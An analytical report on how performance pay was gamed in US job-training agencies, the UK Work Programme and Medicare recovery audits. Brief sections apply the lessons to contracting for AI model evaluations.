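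- each percentage point of local unemployment above the national average lowered the standard by 0.623 points
- each percentage point of welfare recipients among the trainees above the national average lowered it by 0.276 points

If an agency had unemployment 2 points above the norm and a welfare share 10 points above it, but was otherwise average, its standard would be 62.4 − 1.2 − 2.8 = 58.4%.

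States decided how an agency's scores determined its award. Georgia paid the whole award for meeting the standard and nothing extra for exceeding it. In Illinois, the award grew with performance until an agency was 40% above the standard. Indiana paid nothing unless an agency met every standard.

### Who decided when a trainee had finished

The agency chose when to record a trainee's exit from the programme, up to 90 days after training ended, and only the trainee's employment status on the recorded day counted. *Measuring Government Performance* (Courty and Marschke, 1997) and *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) examined how agencies used this freedom.

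If a trainee had a job when training ended, the agency's best strategy was to record the exit at once, before the job could end. If the trainee had no job, its best strategy was to wait and record the exit on the first day of work, reporting a failure only if 90 days passed without a job. Waiting was risky when a trainee already had a job, since about a quarter of the trainees who had a job on exit were no longer in that job three months later.

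Courty and Marschke estimate that this timing raised the employment rate to 58.3%, from the 47.0% it would have been if agencies had recorded every exit on the last day of training. This 11.3-point gain is as large as the allowance the 1987 formula would have made for local unemployment 18 points above the national average. Some trainees would have found jobs during those weeks whatever the agency did, and waiting to record their exits let the agency take credit for them.

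The end of the programme year offered another opportunity. By late June, an agency usually had a stock of people who had finished training within the past 90 days and were still out of work. It could record their exits now or carry them into the next year. Suppose the standard is 60%, 200 people have already left during the year, and 30 unemployed trainees are waiting. The agency's best choice depends on how many of the 200 had jobs:

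- With 140 successes, it can release all 30 and still finish at 140/230, or 60.9%.
- With 130 successes, it can release only 16, which leaves it at 130/216, or 60.2%. It holds the other 14 until July.
- With 110 successes, it has already failed, so it releases all 30 and starts the new year without them.

The figures are invented, but the rule comes from Courty and Marschke's model. In the middle case, the number to release is the number of successes divided by the standard, minus the number who have already left. That gives 130/0.6 − 200, or 16 after rounding down.

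### How the researchers identified the timing

Unemployed trainees waited longer for their exits than employed ones, but this proves little, because an agency might keep an unemployed trainee enrolled to go on helping with the job search. That help should not depend on the agency's score, however. Courty and Marschke found that unemployed trainees exited sooner if they finished training in the last three months of the programme year than if they finished earlier. Among those late finishers, exits came sooner still at agencies either far above the employment standard or well below it. The award rules predict this pattern, and it is hard to think of another reason for the best and worst performers to behave alike.

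The wage measure showed a similar pattern. Some trainees changed employers during the 90 days. When the second job paid less, the agency was more likely to have recorded the exit while the trainee still held the first job.

### What the timing cost

Courty and Marschke conclude that the delays did real damage and were not just a paperwork problem that the Labor Department could have solved by discounting the scores. Trainees gained less in earnings at the agencies that timed exits most. Agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people trained that month gained less from it. Courty and Marschke infer that staff took time away from training to manage the year-end figures.

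The comparison between agencies is the weaker part of this evidence. It covers only 16 of them, and a badly run agency might both train people poorly and watch its figures closely. The June results are harder to explain that way because they come from comparing times of year, although people who train in June may differ from those who train in winter.

In 1988 the Labor Department introduced measures taken 13 weeks after a trainee's exit, and by the early 1990s these had replaced the measures taken on the exit date. Agencies still chose when a trainee left, but they could no longer see the result before choosing. There is some evidence that they responded by giving trainees short-term help, such as transport allowances, that kept them in work until the follow-up date. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes a repeated cycle in which officials set a measure, local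 managers learn to game it, and officials revise it.

Some revisions backfired. The system at first also judged agencies on their cost per employed trainee, but officials dropped this measure because they believed it discouraged long courses. Agencies then offered more vocational classes, which turned out to raise earnings less than the other main kinds of training.

### Short-term scores and long-term gains

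Even if agencies had timed their results honestly, the employment rate would have been a questionable measure of the programme's value. It counts people who would have found work without training. It can also understate the value of good training, because trainees who continue studying earn less at first and more later.

The National JTPA Study measured the gains directly. It randomly assigned accepted applicants to a group that could enrol or a control group that could not enrol for 18 months, then compared the two groups' earnings and employment. The study took seven years and, by one estimate, cost more than $21 million, so this method was far too slow and expensive for yearly awards. But it provided a way to check the cheaper measures.

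Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the short-term measures were only weakly related to long-term gains, and sometimes in the wrong direction. They describe the method in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (2011). Because an experiment can measure a group's average gain but not any one person's, they sorted the adults into 43 overlapping subgroups by traits recorded before random assignment, such as age, schooling and welfare receipt. They then compared each subgroup's average gain with its average score on the programme's own measures.

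For women, higher scores went with smaller earnings gains in 15 of 16 comparisons, though the relationship was seldom strong enough to rule out chance. Each extra dollar in a subgroup's average hourly wage on exit went with an earnings gain $578 smaller over 18 months. The employment measures did better for men. A subgroup whose employment rate on exit was 10 percentage points higher gained about $254 more over the same period. But no measure explained more than about an eighth of the variation in gains for either sex, and the measure that explained the most was negatively related to gains. Measuring three months after exit made it harder for agencies to time their results, but it usually made the predictions worse.

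Some of this weakness is probably due to statistical noise. For example, women who were unemployed when they applied gained an estimated $507 over 18 months, with a standard error of $508. Scores could not have closely predicted such uncertain estimates even if they had tracked the true gains well. However, of six other studies that Heckman and colleagues review, four reached similar conclusions and two had mixed results. One of the four, on Job Corps, a residential training programme for young people, found no systematic difference in measured gains between high-ranked and low-ranked centres.

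The check does not show whether the awards did any good, because it only compares subgroups of trainees. If the awards had made staff work harder and raised every trainee's gain by $100, the differences between subgroups would have stayed the same. Heckman and colleagues know of only one study of that effect in a comparable programme, a British one that found improvements in small teams but not in large ones.

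### How much creaming there was

Because the measures rewarded jobs rather than gains from training, agencies had a reason to admit people who would have done well anyway, a practice known as creaming. Fewer than 5% of eligible people took part each year, so agencies had plenty of room to choose. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, conclude from the available studies that performance systems led to creaming. Two of those studies compared trainees in Tennessee with the eligible population there and found modest signs of it. Cragg (1995) found more creaming where states offered stronger incentives. In a case study of an agency near Chicago, Heinrich found that staff knew the performance goals well and appeared to screen applicants with them in mind.

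Comparisons with the eligible population have a weakness, because they cannot easily separate an agency's choices from people's own decisions to apply. The rules also pushed in the other direction. The adjusted standards made allowances for disadvantaged trainees, and in 1988 nine of the 16 states that Courty and Marschke examined paid agencies for enrolling groups such as school dropouts. (Britain later tried higher prices for harder cases in its Work Programme.)

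It is also unclear how much harm creaming did. If the people most likely to find work also gain the most from training, choosing them makes the programme more efficient. Heckman and colleagues estimated gains at different levels of earnings by assuming that training does not change how people rank by earnings, so that the median earner with training would have been the median earner without it. On that assumption, women in the bottom fifth gained nothing, because they had no earnings in either case. Between the bottom fifth and the 90th percentile, the gain was roughly constant at about $800 over 18 months. Picking a woman likely to be at the 70th percentile over one likely to be at the 40th would therefore have changed the total gain very little.

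The subgroup results do not need this assumption, but they are inconsistent. Women on welfare gained more over 30 months than other women, so creaming would have wasted money. Among men, those who already had jobs gained the most over 18 months, so creaming would have helped. Heckman and colleagues conclude that creaming had only a small overall effect on efficiency, whether positive or negative. Creaming also raises a question of fairness, because the law told agencies to serve both those who could benefit from training and those most in need of it. An agency that turned away the neediest applicants failed part of that duty even if total earnings were unaffected.

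### Choosing which results count in an AI evaluation

The rules let the training agencies see a result before deciding whether to count it, so they raised their scores without falsifying any records. An AI evaluator has the same advantage if it can choose which runs, model versions or test dates go into its report. It might stop testing once its score passes the target, discard a bad run as a technical failure, or postpone a difficult model version until the next contract.

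Suppose a contract pays a bonus if an evaluator detects at least 14 of 20 planted faults, and the evaluator has a 60% chance of detecting each one. It has a 25% chance of earning the bonus from one set of 20. If it can run three independent sets and report the best, the chance rises to 58%, and with five sets it reaches 76%, although the evaluator's detection rate is still 60%. The buyer can prevent this by naming the model version, the dates and the number of runs before testing starts, and by counting every run the evaluator begins, including those it abandons.

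## The UK Work Programme: neglect of harder cases despite higher prices

The US training agencies could admit people who would find work easily and turn others away. One remedy is to pay more for harder cases. The British government tried this nationally in the Work Programme, a scheme for people who were long-term unemployed or at risk of becoming so. Between June 2011 and March 2017, the programme received about two million referrals and cost around £2.9 billion.

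The Department for Work and Pensions hired 18 main contractors, most of them private companies, to cover 18 areas of Great Britain. Each area had two or three contractors, and the department divided new participants between them at random, so no contractor could fill its places with easy cases. But contractors could decide how much help each person received over the next two years. The department chose this "black box" approach because it thought earlier programmes had prescribed too much. Contractors could therefore still concentrate their help on the people who were easiest to place in jobs ("creaming") and give the rest little help ("parking").

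### How the fees worked

The department's design paper, *The Work Programme*, describes three kinds of payment for each participant. A contractor received a start fee when someone joined and a job-outcome payment once that person had worked for three or six months, depending on their group. It then received a sustainment payment for every further four weeks in work, for up to two years in the hardest cases. These waiting periods left contractors less room for the timing tricks that the US agencies had used.

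These were the maximum fees for four of the main groups in the first year. Jobseeker's Allowance is a benefit for people looking for work, and Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) is for people whose health limits the work they can do.

| Group | Start fee | Job outcome | Sustainment | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker's Allowance, aged 18–24 | £400 | £1,200 | £2,200 | £3,800 |
| Jobseeker's Allowance, aged 25 and over | £400 | £1,200 | £2,800 | £4,400 |
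| ESA, attendance compulsory | £600 | £1,200 | £4,700 | £6,500 |
| ESA, attendance compulsory, recently on older incapacity benefits | £600 | £3,500 | £9,600 | £13,700 |

A contractor could therefore earn up to 3.6 times as much for someone in the hardest group as for a young jobseeker. For most ESA claimants, though, the job-outcome payment was £1,200, the same as for a young jobseeker. Nearly all the extra money came from sustainment payments, which the contractor received only if the person stayed in work for many more months.

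The department halved the start fee by 2013 and abolished it in April 2014. From then on, a contractor earned nothing from a participant who never found lasting work. The caseload was also becoming harder. In *The Work Programme* (2014), the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, expected ESA claimants to make up more than 40% of referrals between 2014 and 2016. Contractors would have to fund more of the expensive cases themselves.

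The higher prices were meant to stop contractors from neglecting hard cases. If the fee rises in line with the cost of placing someone, a contractor earns as much from a hard case as from an easy one. To set the prices, officials estimated how much the government would save in benefits when someone found lasting work, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Work Programme evaluation* (2014). They combined this with estimates of contractors' costs from earlier programmes.

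Officials sorted people into nine groups, mostly by the benefit they received, which was a rough guide to how much help they needed. *Creaming and Parking in Quasi-Marketised Welfare-to-Work Schemes* (Carter and Whitworth, 2015) quotes Chris Grayling, then employment minister, who wanted groups that were simple to administer and left no room for debate. He accepted that people would vary within each group but thought the average gave contractors a sensible basis to work with. The simple groups had an advantage because contractors could not argue about which benefit a person received, whereas they could have disputed every official judgement about how employable someone was.

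### Results for easier and harder groups

By March 2014 the first participants had completed their two years. The National Audit Office compared the share who found lasting work with what the department and the contractors had expected:

| | Jobseekers aged 25 and over | New ESA claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors' forecast when bidding | 42% | 24% |
| Department's expectation | 39% | 22% |
| Department's minimum | 33% | 22% |
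| Result for those who had completed | 27% | 11% |
| Comparable earlier programmes | 26% and 34% | 12% |

Work counted as lasting after six months for the jobseekers and three months for the ESA claimants. The figures for earlier programmes are estimates, since those programmes counted results differently. Both groups fell well short of expectations, but the harder group achieved only half the expected rate. The department had wanted the programme to narrow the gap between easier and harder groups, but it had not.

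Poor health can keep people out of work however much help they get, so these results do not prove neglect. The results also improved over time. About 4% of the first ESA claimants to join achieved a job outcome within a year, compared with 9% of those who joined in early 2013.

### Spending on the harder group

Contractors' spending plans are more direct evidence of neglect. The National Audit Office reviewed estimates from 20 contracts. When bidding, the contractors planned to spend an average of £1,360 on each new ESA claimant. They later cut the planned amount to £630, less than the £870 planned for each person in the largest jobseeker group. All three figures are the contractors' own forecasts, not audited accounts.

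The fees themselves explain much of the cut. Leaving out the start fee, a new ESA claimant was worth at most £5,900 and a jobseeker aged 25 or over at most £3,995. But contractors earned these fees only for people who found lasting work, so the average income per participant was at most:

- £5,900 × 22% = £1,298 for ESA claimants at the success rate the department expected
- £5,900 × 11% = £649 for ESA claimants at the actual rate
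- £3,995 × 27% = £1,079 for jobseekers at the actual rate

ESA claimants therefore brought in less money per person than jobseekers despite the higher fees, as contractors complained. The maximum fee for an ESA claimant would have had to be about £9,800 to match the income per jobseeker. Including the start fees paid in the early years narrows the gap but does not close it.

Helping someone can be profitable even when average income is low, because the profit depends on how much the help improves the person's chances. With a fee of £5,900, an extra £1,000 of support pays for itself if it raises the chance of lasting work by at least 17 percentage points. With a fee of £3,995, the rise must be at least 25 points. The higher price made it easier to justify spending on ESA claimants, but few contractors could have expected a 17-point rise, because that was more than the group's entire success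 rate.

The department had poor information when it set these prices. It required contractors to do 10% better than the results it expected without the programme, so a minimum of 22% implies that officials thought about 20% of new ESA claimants would find lasting work on their own. Only 11% did so with the programme's help. The department later accepted that its minimum had been too high.

Contractors gave other reasons for spending less. Some had never used the payment groups to allocate support, because they preferred to judge each person's needs. Others said that people further from work often did better with group sessions or less frequent contact. The contractors' expected profits were also 57% lower than in their bids, so they would probably have cut some services whatever the fees for each group.

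### What staff and participants reported

Some contractors rated new participants green, amber or red. An employee of one subcontractor, quoted by Carter and Whitworth, said that staff saw green participants once or twice a week and amber ones about once a fortnight, while a red participant might get one phone call a month. The employee said colleagues avoided the word "parking" "because it's politically incorrect, but it's happening". The first official evaluation also concluded that contractors were creaming and parking despite the higher fees. Public Finance's *PAC highlights Work Programme flaws* reported that Margaret Hodge, who chaired the parliamentary committee that examines public spending, said the same in 2014.

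Participants' accounts are more mixed. *Work Programme Evaluation* (Meager, Newton and colleagues, 2014) combined a large national survey with in-depth interviews. Most participants received help with CVs, job searches and interviews, but few were sent to specialists for help with health, housing or caring responsibilities. Disabled people were significantly more likely than others to say they had received too little support.

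Yet most participants thought their support was adequate. After two years, only older people reported significantly less frequent appointments than others, and people with health conditions were somewhat less likely than average to want more meetings. This suggests that harder cases lacked suitable help more than they lacked appointments. For example, an ESA claimant who saw an adviser every fortnight to work on a CV could still be parked if untreated back pain was what kept them out of work.

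Meager and colleagues also found that people who saw their advisers more often tended to spend longer in work. More contact may have helped them, but contractors may also have given more of it to the people they already expected to place, which would be a sign of creaming.

### One price for very different people

In *Work Programme evaluation*, Foster, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed and surveyed contractors and found that the price differences had little effect on whom the contractors prioritised. Contractors said that people's needs varied too much within each group and that the payment scheme was too complicated to manage services by. They also said that the people with the greatest needs sometimes cost more to help than the fee covered. When contractors did improve services for ESA claimants, closer supervision by the department seemed to influence them more than the prices did.

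Carter and Whitworth measured the variation within groups. The department had not published records of individual participants, so they used a national household survey to find 528 people who would have belonged to one of four payment groups, which together accounted for about 90% of the programme's referrals. Over roughly a year, 18% of the 528 moved into lasting work. Payment group was almost no help in predicting which people did.

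Carter and Whitworth then built a statistical model from personal characteristics and ranked people by their predicted chance of finding lasting work. About 37% of the top tenth found lasting work, against less than 2% of the bottom tenth. They tested the model on the same people they had used to build it, which makes it look more accurate than it would be for new participants. The sample was also small. Even so, a contractor's staff, who met participants in person, could probably tell who was likely to succeed at least as well as a survey could.

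An average price fails in a mixed group. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, half would cost £1,000 each to place in work and half would cost £6,000 each. A fee of £4,000 per placement would exceed the average cost of £3,500 but fall £2,000 short of the cost of placing each person in the harder half.

| | Fees | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor places everyone | £400,000 | £350,000 | £50,000 |
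| Contractor places only the easy half | £200,000 | £50,000 | £150,000 |

At a fee of £4,000 per placement, the contractor makes £3,000 on each easy case and loses £2,000 on each hard one, so it earns three times as much by neglecting the hard half as by placing everyone. The buyer pays four times what the easy placements cost and gets nothing for the other 50 people. Raising the fee to £5,000 only increases the contractor's profit, because it would still lose £1,000 on each hard case. The fee has to exceed £6,000 for the hard cases to be profitable, and the buyer would then pay more than £600,000 for work that costs £350,000.

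If the buyer could tell the two kinds of people apart, it could offer £1,100 for easy cases and £6,600 for hard ones, and the contractor would place everyone for £385,000. But if the buyer mistakenly put ten hard cases in the easy group and ten easy cases in the hard group, the contractor would neglect those hard cases, because the fee would be far below the cost of placing them. It would also make £5,600 on each of the ten misclassified easy cases.

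Carter and Whitworth propose grouping people by their predicted chance of finding work, as Australia does. This would reduce such errors but not eliminate them. They acknowledge that Australia has had to reform its system repeatedly because contractors neglected harder cases ("parking") and gamed the system, and because people were put in the wrong groups.

### Promises of minimum service

As a second safeguard against parking, the department required each contractor to promise every participant a minimum service. A contractor had to pay £5,000 towards the cost of an investigation if it failed to resolve a complaint and an independent examiner found it at fault. But the department let contractors write their own promises. The 18 contractors wrote 212 in total, and only four made different promises to different groups. Carter and Whitworth describe many of the promises as vague and doubt that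 the department could have enforced some of them.

Typical standards covered how often staff would contact a participant and whether the participant had a CV. Contractors could meet these standards without giving much useful help. Some staff complained that the paperwork took time away from finding people jobs. Few participants used the standards to demand better service, and one organisation recalled two cases among about 1,700 people.

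The department could not monitor 212 standards effectively and introduced a new system in 2013. Its officers checked 1,000 randomly chosen case files a month and found that 46% of participants had had no contact with their contractor in the previous two months. This is weak evidence of widespread parking because the sample included people who had already left the programme. The department also did not break the results down by payment group, so they could not show whether contractors were neglecting the harder groups in particular.

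### Errors in measuring the results

Paying for jobs also required the department to count them correctly. It checked a sample of each contractor's job-outcome claims and cut the contractor's total payment in proportion to the errors, which saved £21 million by March 2014. The contracts did not let it do this for sustainment payments, where it estimated losses of £11 million. Tax records also suggested that contractors had not claimed for about 26,000 genuine job outcomes, around 9% of the total. They may not have known about these jobs, or may have feared a penalty for claims they could not prove.

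The bonus for high performance went wrong because the department measured performance by dividing each year's job outcomes by the same year's referrals, although many of the people who found work had joined earlier. Suppose a contractor takes on 1,000 people in one year and 600 in the next, and 300 of the first group achieve job outcomes in the second year. Its score for the second year is 300/600, or 50%, although only 30% of the first group succeeded.

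Referrals to the Work Programme were falling, which inflated the scores on every contract. The National Audit Office reported that all 40 contracts, including the worst, were likely to earn bonuses in 2014–15, at a total cost of £31 million. An accurate measure would have produced bonuses of £6 million. The inflated scores also made it harder to remove poor contractors. When the department decided to end one contract for poor performance, it could not show that the contractor had missed its minimum performance level, so it had to use a voluntary break clause and negotiate the termination costs.

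### What the programme achieved

For years nobody could say how many of the jobs were due to the programme, because the department had launched it everywhere at once and left no comparison group. In 2014 the Public Accounts Committee's *Work programme* called for control groups in this and future schemes.

*The Work Programme* (Kay and Marlow, 2020), by two analysts at the department, used the end of the programme to compare two groups of people aged 25 and over who had been claiming benefits as jobseekers for a year. Those who reached that point between January and March 2017 could still join the programme, while those who reached it in the next three months could not. Over the following two years, the first group spent an average of 17 more days in work and 26 fewer days on benefits than the second.

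Only 38% of the first group took part. If the whole difference came from them, each participant gained about 46 days in work and spent 70 fewer days on benefits. Changes in the job market between the two periods could have affected these figures, and Kay and Marlow give ranges of 30 to 63 more days in work and 46 to 94 fewer on benefits. For each £1 spent, the government recovered an estimated £1.50 within two years through lower benefit spending and higher tax revenue. The estimate rises to £3.21 if the gains continued at the same level for another two years.

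These are good results for an employment programme, but they cover only the largest payment group, which was one of the easier ones, and only the programme's last months. They don't measure outcomes for ESA claimants, and an average gain can hide neglect of the hardest cases within the group. Kay and Marlow found some evidence that contractors gave less attention to people who were further from being ready for work.

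The estimate also cannot show that paying by results caused the gains. The comparison group received ordinary job-centre support, so the 46 days reflect everything the programme added, including up to two years of regular contact with an adviser. The same support might have worked as well, or better, under a flat fee. The clearest benefit of the payment terms was that the department paid less when contractors placed fewer people. It had expected to pay them £1.7 billion by March 2014 but paid £1.4 billion. Even so, each job outcome cost more than planned (£4,650 instead of £4,074), because the start fees were due whether or not anyone found work.

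### Successor programmes

The next large scheme was the Work and Health Programme, announced in November 2017. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Work and Health Programme Evaluation* describes it as voluntary for disabled people and also open to long-term unemployed people. The department still intended to pay mostly by results, but its later specification combined outcome payments with a delivery fee and an "accelerator".

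An accelerator raises the payment per job as a contractor places more of its caseload. In the example above, the buyer could pay £1,100 for each of the first 50 placements and £6,600 for each of the next 50. The contractor would place the easy cases first, and the higher price would then be enough to make the hard ones worth placing. The total would again be £385,000, but nobody would have to decide in advance which cases were easy and which were hard. The buyer would still need to know roughly how many easy cases there were. If there were 60 instead of 50, it would pay the higher price for ten of them.

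Connect to Work, a newer programme, relies more on checking how contractors do the work. It uses two established models of supported employment, each with a "fidelity scale" that scores how closely a service follows the model. In March 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions' *Fidelity Assurance* (2025) invited bids from outside suppliers to support these checks across England and Wales. The checks make it harder for a contractor to neglect someone by offering little more than a monthly phone call, though a service can follow a model closely and still find few people jobs.

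### Higher fees for high-risk AI tests

A buyer of AI evaluations could easily repeat the Work Programme's mistake by paying more for tests in a "high-risk" category. Suppose a government pays $50,000 for any test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. An evaluator could run an automated set of questions for $10,000, or spend $300,000 on a trial in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. Both tests are in the category and earn the same fee, so the evaluator runs the questions and makes $40,000. Doubling the fee raises that profit to $90,000 but still leaves the trial unprofitable.

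Payment per flaw has the same weakness as the ESA fee. If a buyer pays twice as much for flaws in a difficult area, but a week's search there is only a fifth as likely to find one, the expected reward for that week is 60% lower than in an easy area. The fee would have to be five times the easy-area fee to make the two areas equally attractive.

If the buyer can describe a test in advance, it can price that test separately, using quotes from several evaluators, and refuse cheaper substitutes. It could also borrow the accelerator, for example by listing ten required tests in the contract and holding back most of the money for the last few completed, usually the expensive ones. The evaluator could still do those tests badly, so the buyer would have to check how it did them as well as whether it finished them.

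## Medicare recovery auditors: a share of the money they find

Medicare's recovery auditors are private firms that check payments Medicare has already made and keep a percentage of each improper payment they correct. They are therefore paid for finding mistakes, whereas the Work Programme paid contractors for success. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, tried this arrangement in six states from 2005 to 2008 and extended it nationwide in 2009, with one firm for each of four regions. The Senate Finance Committee notes that Medicare's other review contractors receive fixed amounts based on their costs.

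The programme grew quickly after 2011, when CMS first let the auditors challenge hospital admissions as unnecessary. *Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) reports that the payments the auditors reclaimed rose from $229 million in 2010 to $3.15 billion in 2012.

### How a review works and what it pays

An auditor first uses software to search Medicare's payment records for suspicious claims. For nearly all the hospital stays it selects, a nurse or medical coder then requests the patient's records and decides whether Medicare paid the right amount. In 2011, these reviewers found an overpayment in 37% of cases, an underpayment in 6%, and no error in the other 57%, for which the auditor earned nothing.

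A hospital that was overpaid must return the excess but pays no further penalty. It can appeal first to the contractor that processes Medicare's claims, then to a contractor independent of the first, then to an administrative law judge. Two higher levels of appeal follow, the last in federal court.

Each firm negotiated its own fee, between 9% and 12.5% of the amount corrected. The fee also applies to underpayments, so an auditor is paid for finding that Medicare owes a hospital money. One of the original contracts set the same rate, 12.45%, for both kinds of error. But the definition of an underpayment is narrow. CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025), which sets the current terms for three of the programme's five regions, counts as underpayments some cases where a provider gave 30 minutes of therapy but billed for 15. It excludes a heart test that the provider performed but forgot to bill.

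If the hospital wins at any level of appeal, the auditor must repay its fee but faces no further penalty. Suppose an auditor has reviewed a $10,000 stay and cannot tell whether the admission was necessary. At a 12% fee, it earns $1,200 if it reports an overpayment and nothing if it reports no error. If hospitals appeal 31% of findings, roughly the rate in 2013, and win three-quarters of their appeals in cases this doubtful, the auditor keeps the fee 77% of the time. Reporting an overpayment then earns about $920 on average, which gives the auditor a reason to rule against the hospital when in doubt.

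### The concentration on short stays

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed sum for most inpatient stays, based on the patient's condition and treatment, not the length of the stay. Short stays were therefore very profitable. Shi cites an official estimate that Medicare paid twice as much for short stays, relative to their cost, as for longer ones.

The auditors concentrated on short inpatient stays. JD Supra, a legal news service, reports that inpatient hospital claims accounted for over 94% of the overpayments identified in fiscal year 2013, and that many of the top findings concerned short stays. Often the patient had needed care, and the dispute was over whether the hospital should have admitted them or treated them as an outpatient.

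This resembles creaming. An auditor could see the length of a stay before requesting any records, and Medicare usually took back the whole payment when an admission was found unnecessary. But CMS had told the auditors to look for unnecessary admissions, and searching where errors are common and expensive is sensible, so we can't tell from the concentration alone how much the fee distorted the auditors' choices.

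The programme came to depend on one kind of finding, that a patient should not have been admitted as an inpatient. CMS, and later Congress, barred the auditors from reviewing that question for admissions between October 2013 and September 2015. Corrections fell from $2.57 billion in fiscal 2014 to $441 million in fiscal 2015, according to CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2015*. CMS attributes much of the fall to the ban, although the process of awarding new contracts also reduced the number of reviews.

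### Three reversal rates from one year of appeals

Hospitals and other providers appealed 500,629 claims in fiscal 2013, or 30.7% of all overpayment findings, and won 151,645 decisions. CMS reported a success rate of 18.1%, which it calculated by dividing the wins by the total number of appeal decisions. Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare RAC 2013 results* quotes the agency's warning that a claim could count more than once in that total. A claim that a hospital lost at both the first and second levels of appeal in the same year counted as two decisions.

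The same 151,645 wins give very different rates depending on the denominator:

| Wins as a share of | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All appeal decisions | 836,849 | 18.1% |
| Claims that providers appealed | 500,629 | 30.3% |
| All overpayment findings | about 1.63 million | 9.3% |

The last two rates are approximate because some of the decisions were on appeals from earlier years. Hospitals could cite the middle figure as evidence that auditors were careless. The government could respond with the bottom one, since providers had accepted most findings without appealing. But the 9.3% probably understates the errors, because a hospital may not appeal a wrong finding if the appeal would cost more than the claim is worth.

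The overall rate also combines two very different kinds of review. Gallegos reports that providers won 11% of decisions on claims under Part A, which covers hospital care, and 60% of those on medical equipment. The overall rate therefore overstates how often providers won against the hospital reviews, which brought in nearly all the money.

Medicare officials did not see every reversal as an auditor's mistake. Judges at the third level of appeal owe Medicare's guidance only "substantial deference", so they can overturn a finding that applied the guidance correctly. For that reason, CMS chose not to tie the auditors' incentives to these judges' decisions.

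The judges could not keep up, and CMS acknowledged that appeals over short stays had contributed to the backlog. Bricker's *CMS awards next round of RAC contracts* describes an appeal in 2016 as taking several years. In August 2014 CMS offered to return part of the disputed money to hospitals that dropped their appeals. The auditors' fees did not depend on what the hearings cost the government. CMS's figure for the programme's net savings in 2015 omits the programme's costs at the third and fourth levels of appeal.

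### What CMS changed

CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* pairs complaints from hospitals with changes to the rules. An update with the same title, CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017), gives the dates on which they took effect. These are the changes that bear most directly on the auditors' incentives:

| What auditors could do before | New rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
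| Report doubtful findings without a penalty for a high error rate | Accuracy of at least 95%, and fewer than 10% of findings reversed at the first appeal | May 2015 |
| Reject an admission after the hospital's deadline for billing it another way | Six-month limit on these reviews if the hospital bills promptly | May 2015 |
| Concentrate on inpatient claims | Auditors must cover all types of claim | December 2015 |
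| Request as many records from a careful hospital as from a careless one of similar size | Limits on requests rise and fall with the share of a hospital's claims that fail review | January 2016 |
| Aim every request at one type of claim | Limits spread across the hospital's types of claim | January 2016 |
| Collect the fee while the hospital was still appealing | No fee until after the second level of appeal | October 2016 |

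A hospital has one year after treatment to submit a claim, but auditors could look back three years and had no financial reason to act before the hospital's deadline. If an auditor rejected an admission after that deadline, the hospital could no longer bill for the same care as outpatient treatment and lost the entire payment.

The reversal threshold is weaker than it looks because it counts only the first level of appeal, where the contractor that processes Medicare's claims reviews the auditor's finding. It also leaves out claims that failed for lack of documents or that the hospital corrected during the appeal. An auditor could therefore stay below 10% and still lose regularly before the administrative law judges.

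The auditors objected most strongly to the delay in their fees. Under the old terms, an auditor could use the fee during an appeal and repay it later if necessary. Under the new terms, it had to pay its reviewers while it waited for the fee, which is harder for a firm with little capital. One auditor, CGI Federal, formally protested against the new terms before CMS awarded the contracts, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. CGI also sued, and Healthcare Dive reports that it did not win any of the contracts awarded in 2016.

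### The rules in force now

Under the 2025 terms, CMS must approve each review topic before an auditor can request records, and the auditor must publish the topic two weeks in advance. The auditor has 30 days after receiving the records to reach a decision. The hospital has another 30 days to dispute the decision with the auditor, including doctor to doctor, before Medicare starts to recover the money. CMS can penalize poor work by cutting the number of records an auditor may request, withdrawing approval for its topics or ending its contract.

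The terms also raise the contingent fee for accuracy. Each month a separate contractor checks some of the auditor's decisions, and the fee rises by 0.2 percentage points for every percentage point of accuracy above 95%. If more than 90% of first-level appeals are decided in the auditor's favor, the fee rises by another 0.1 percentage points for every percentage point above 90%.

The accuracy bonus is small but can outweigh the profit from wrong findings. Suppose an auditor recovers $100 million at a 13% fee and is 97% accurate. Adding 1% more findings, all of them wrong and none appealed, would earn it another $130,000. But its accuracy would fall by about one point, reducing its fee on all its recoveries by about $200,000 in total. Wrong findings would therefore lose it money even without appeals, as long as the separate contractor recognises them as wrong and they are of roughly average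 size.

Recoveries are now much smaller than at the peak. CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Integrity Programs for Fiscal Year (FY) 2024* (2025) reports that auditors identified $487 million in overpayments and $37 million in underpayments. Medicare recovered $382 million of the overpayments. Most of the money came from outpatient claims.

### What the audits saved

Shi compared hospitals within 100 miles of each other on opposite sides of a border between two auditors' regions. A simple comparison between heavily and lightly audited hospitals would be misleading, because auditors choose hospitals where they expect to find errors. In 2011, for example, one auditor reviewed 1.44% of admissions at an Oklahoma hospital, while another reviewed an average of 5.42% at neighbouring hospitals in Kansas. For each hospital, Shi measured the auditor's aggressiveness by how often it reviewed other hospitals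 in the same state, so that the hospital's own conduct would not affect the measure.

Before 2011, admissions followed similar trends on both sides of the borders. Each extra percentage point of admissions reviewed in 2011 led to 1.9% fewer Medicare admissions and 4.6% fewer short stays by 2012. Admissions stayed down in 2014 and 2015, although auditing had slowed by then.

Shi's estimates of the money saved at an average hospital, for each extra percentage point reviewed, depend on how much Medicare gave back in the 2014 settlement:

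| Total by 2015 | Without the settlement | With the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Payments recovered | $721,000 | $232,000 |
| Spending avoided because hospitals admitted fewer patients | $1.85 million | $1.85 million |
| Auditors' fees | $88,000 | $88,000 |
| Savings per dollar of fees | $29 | $24 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 72% | 89% |

The fees are the same in both columns because the auditors had collected them before the settlement. Those fees were about 12% of the money the auditors originally recovered, but 38% of what Medicare kept. The 2025 terms prevent a repeat by basing the fee only on what remains after any settlement.

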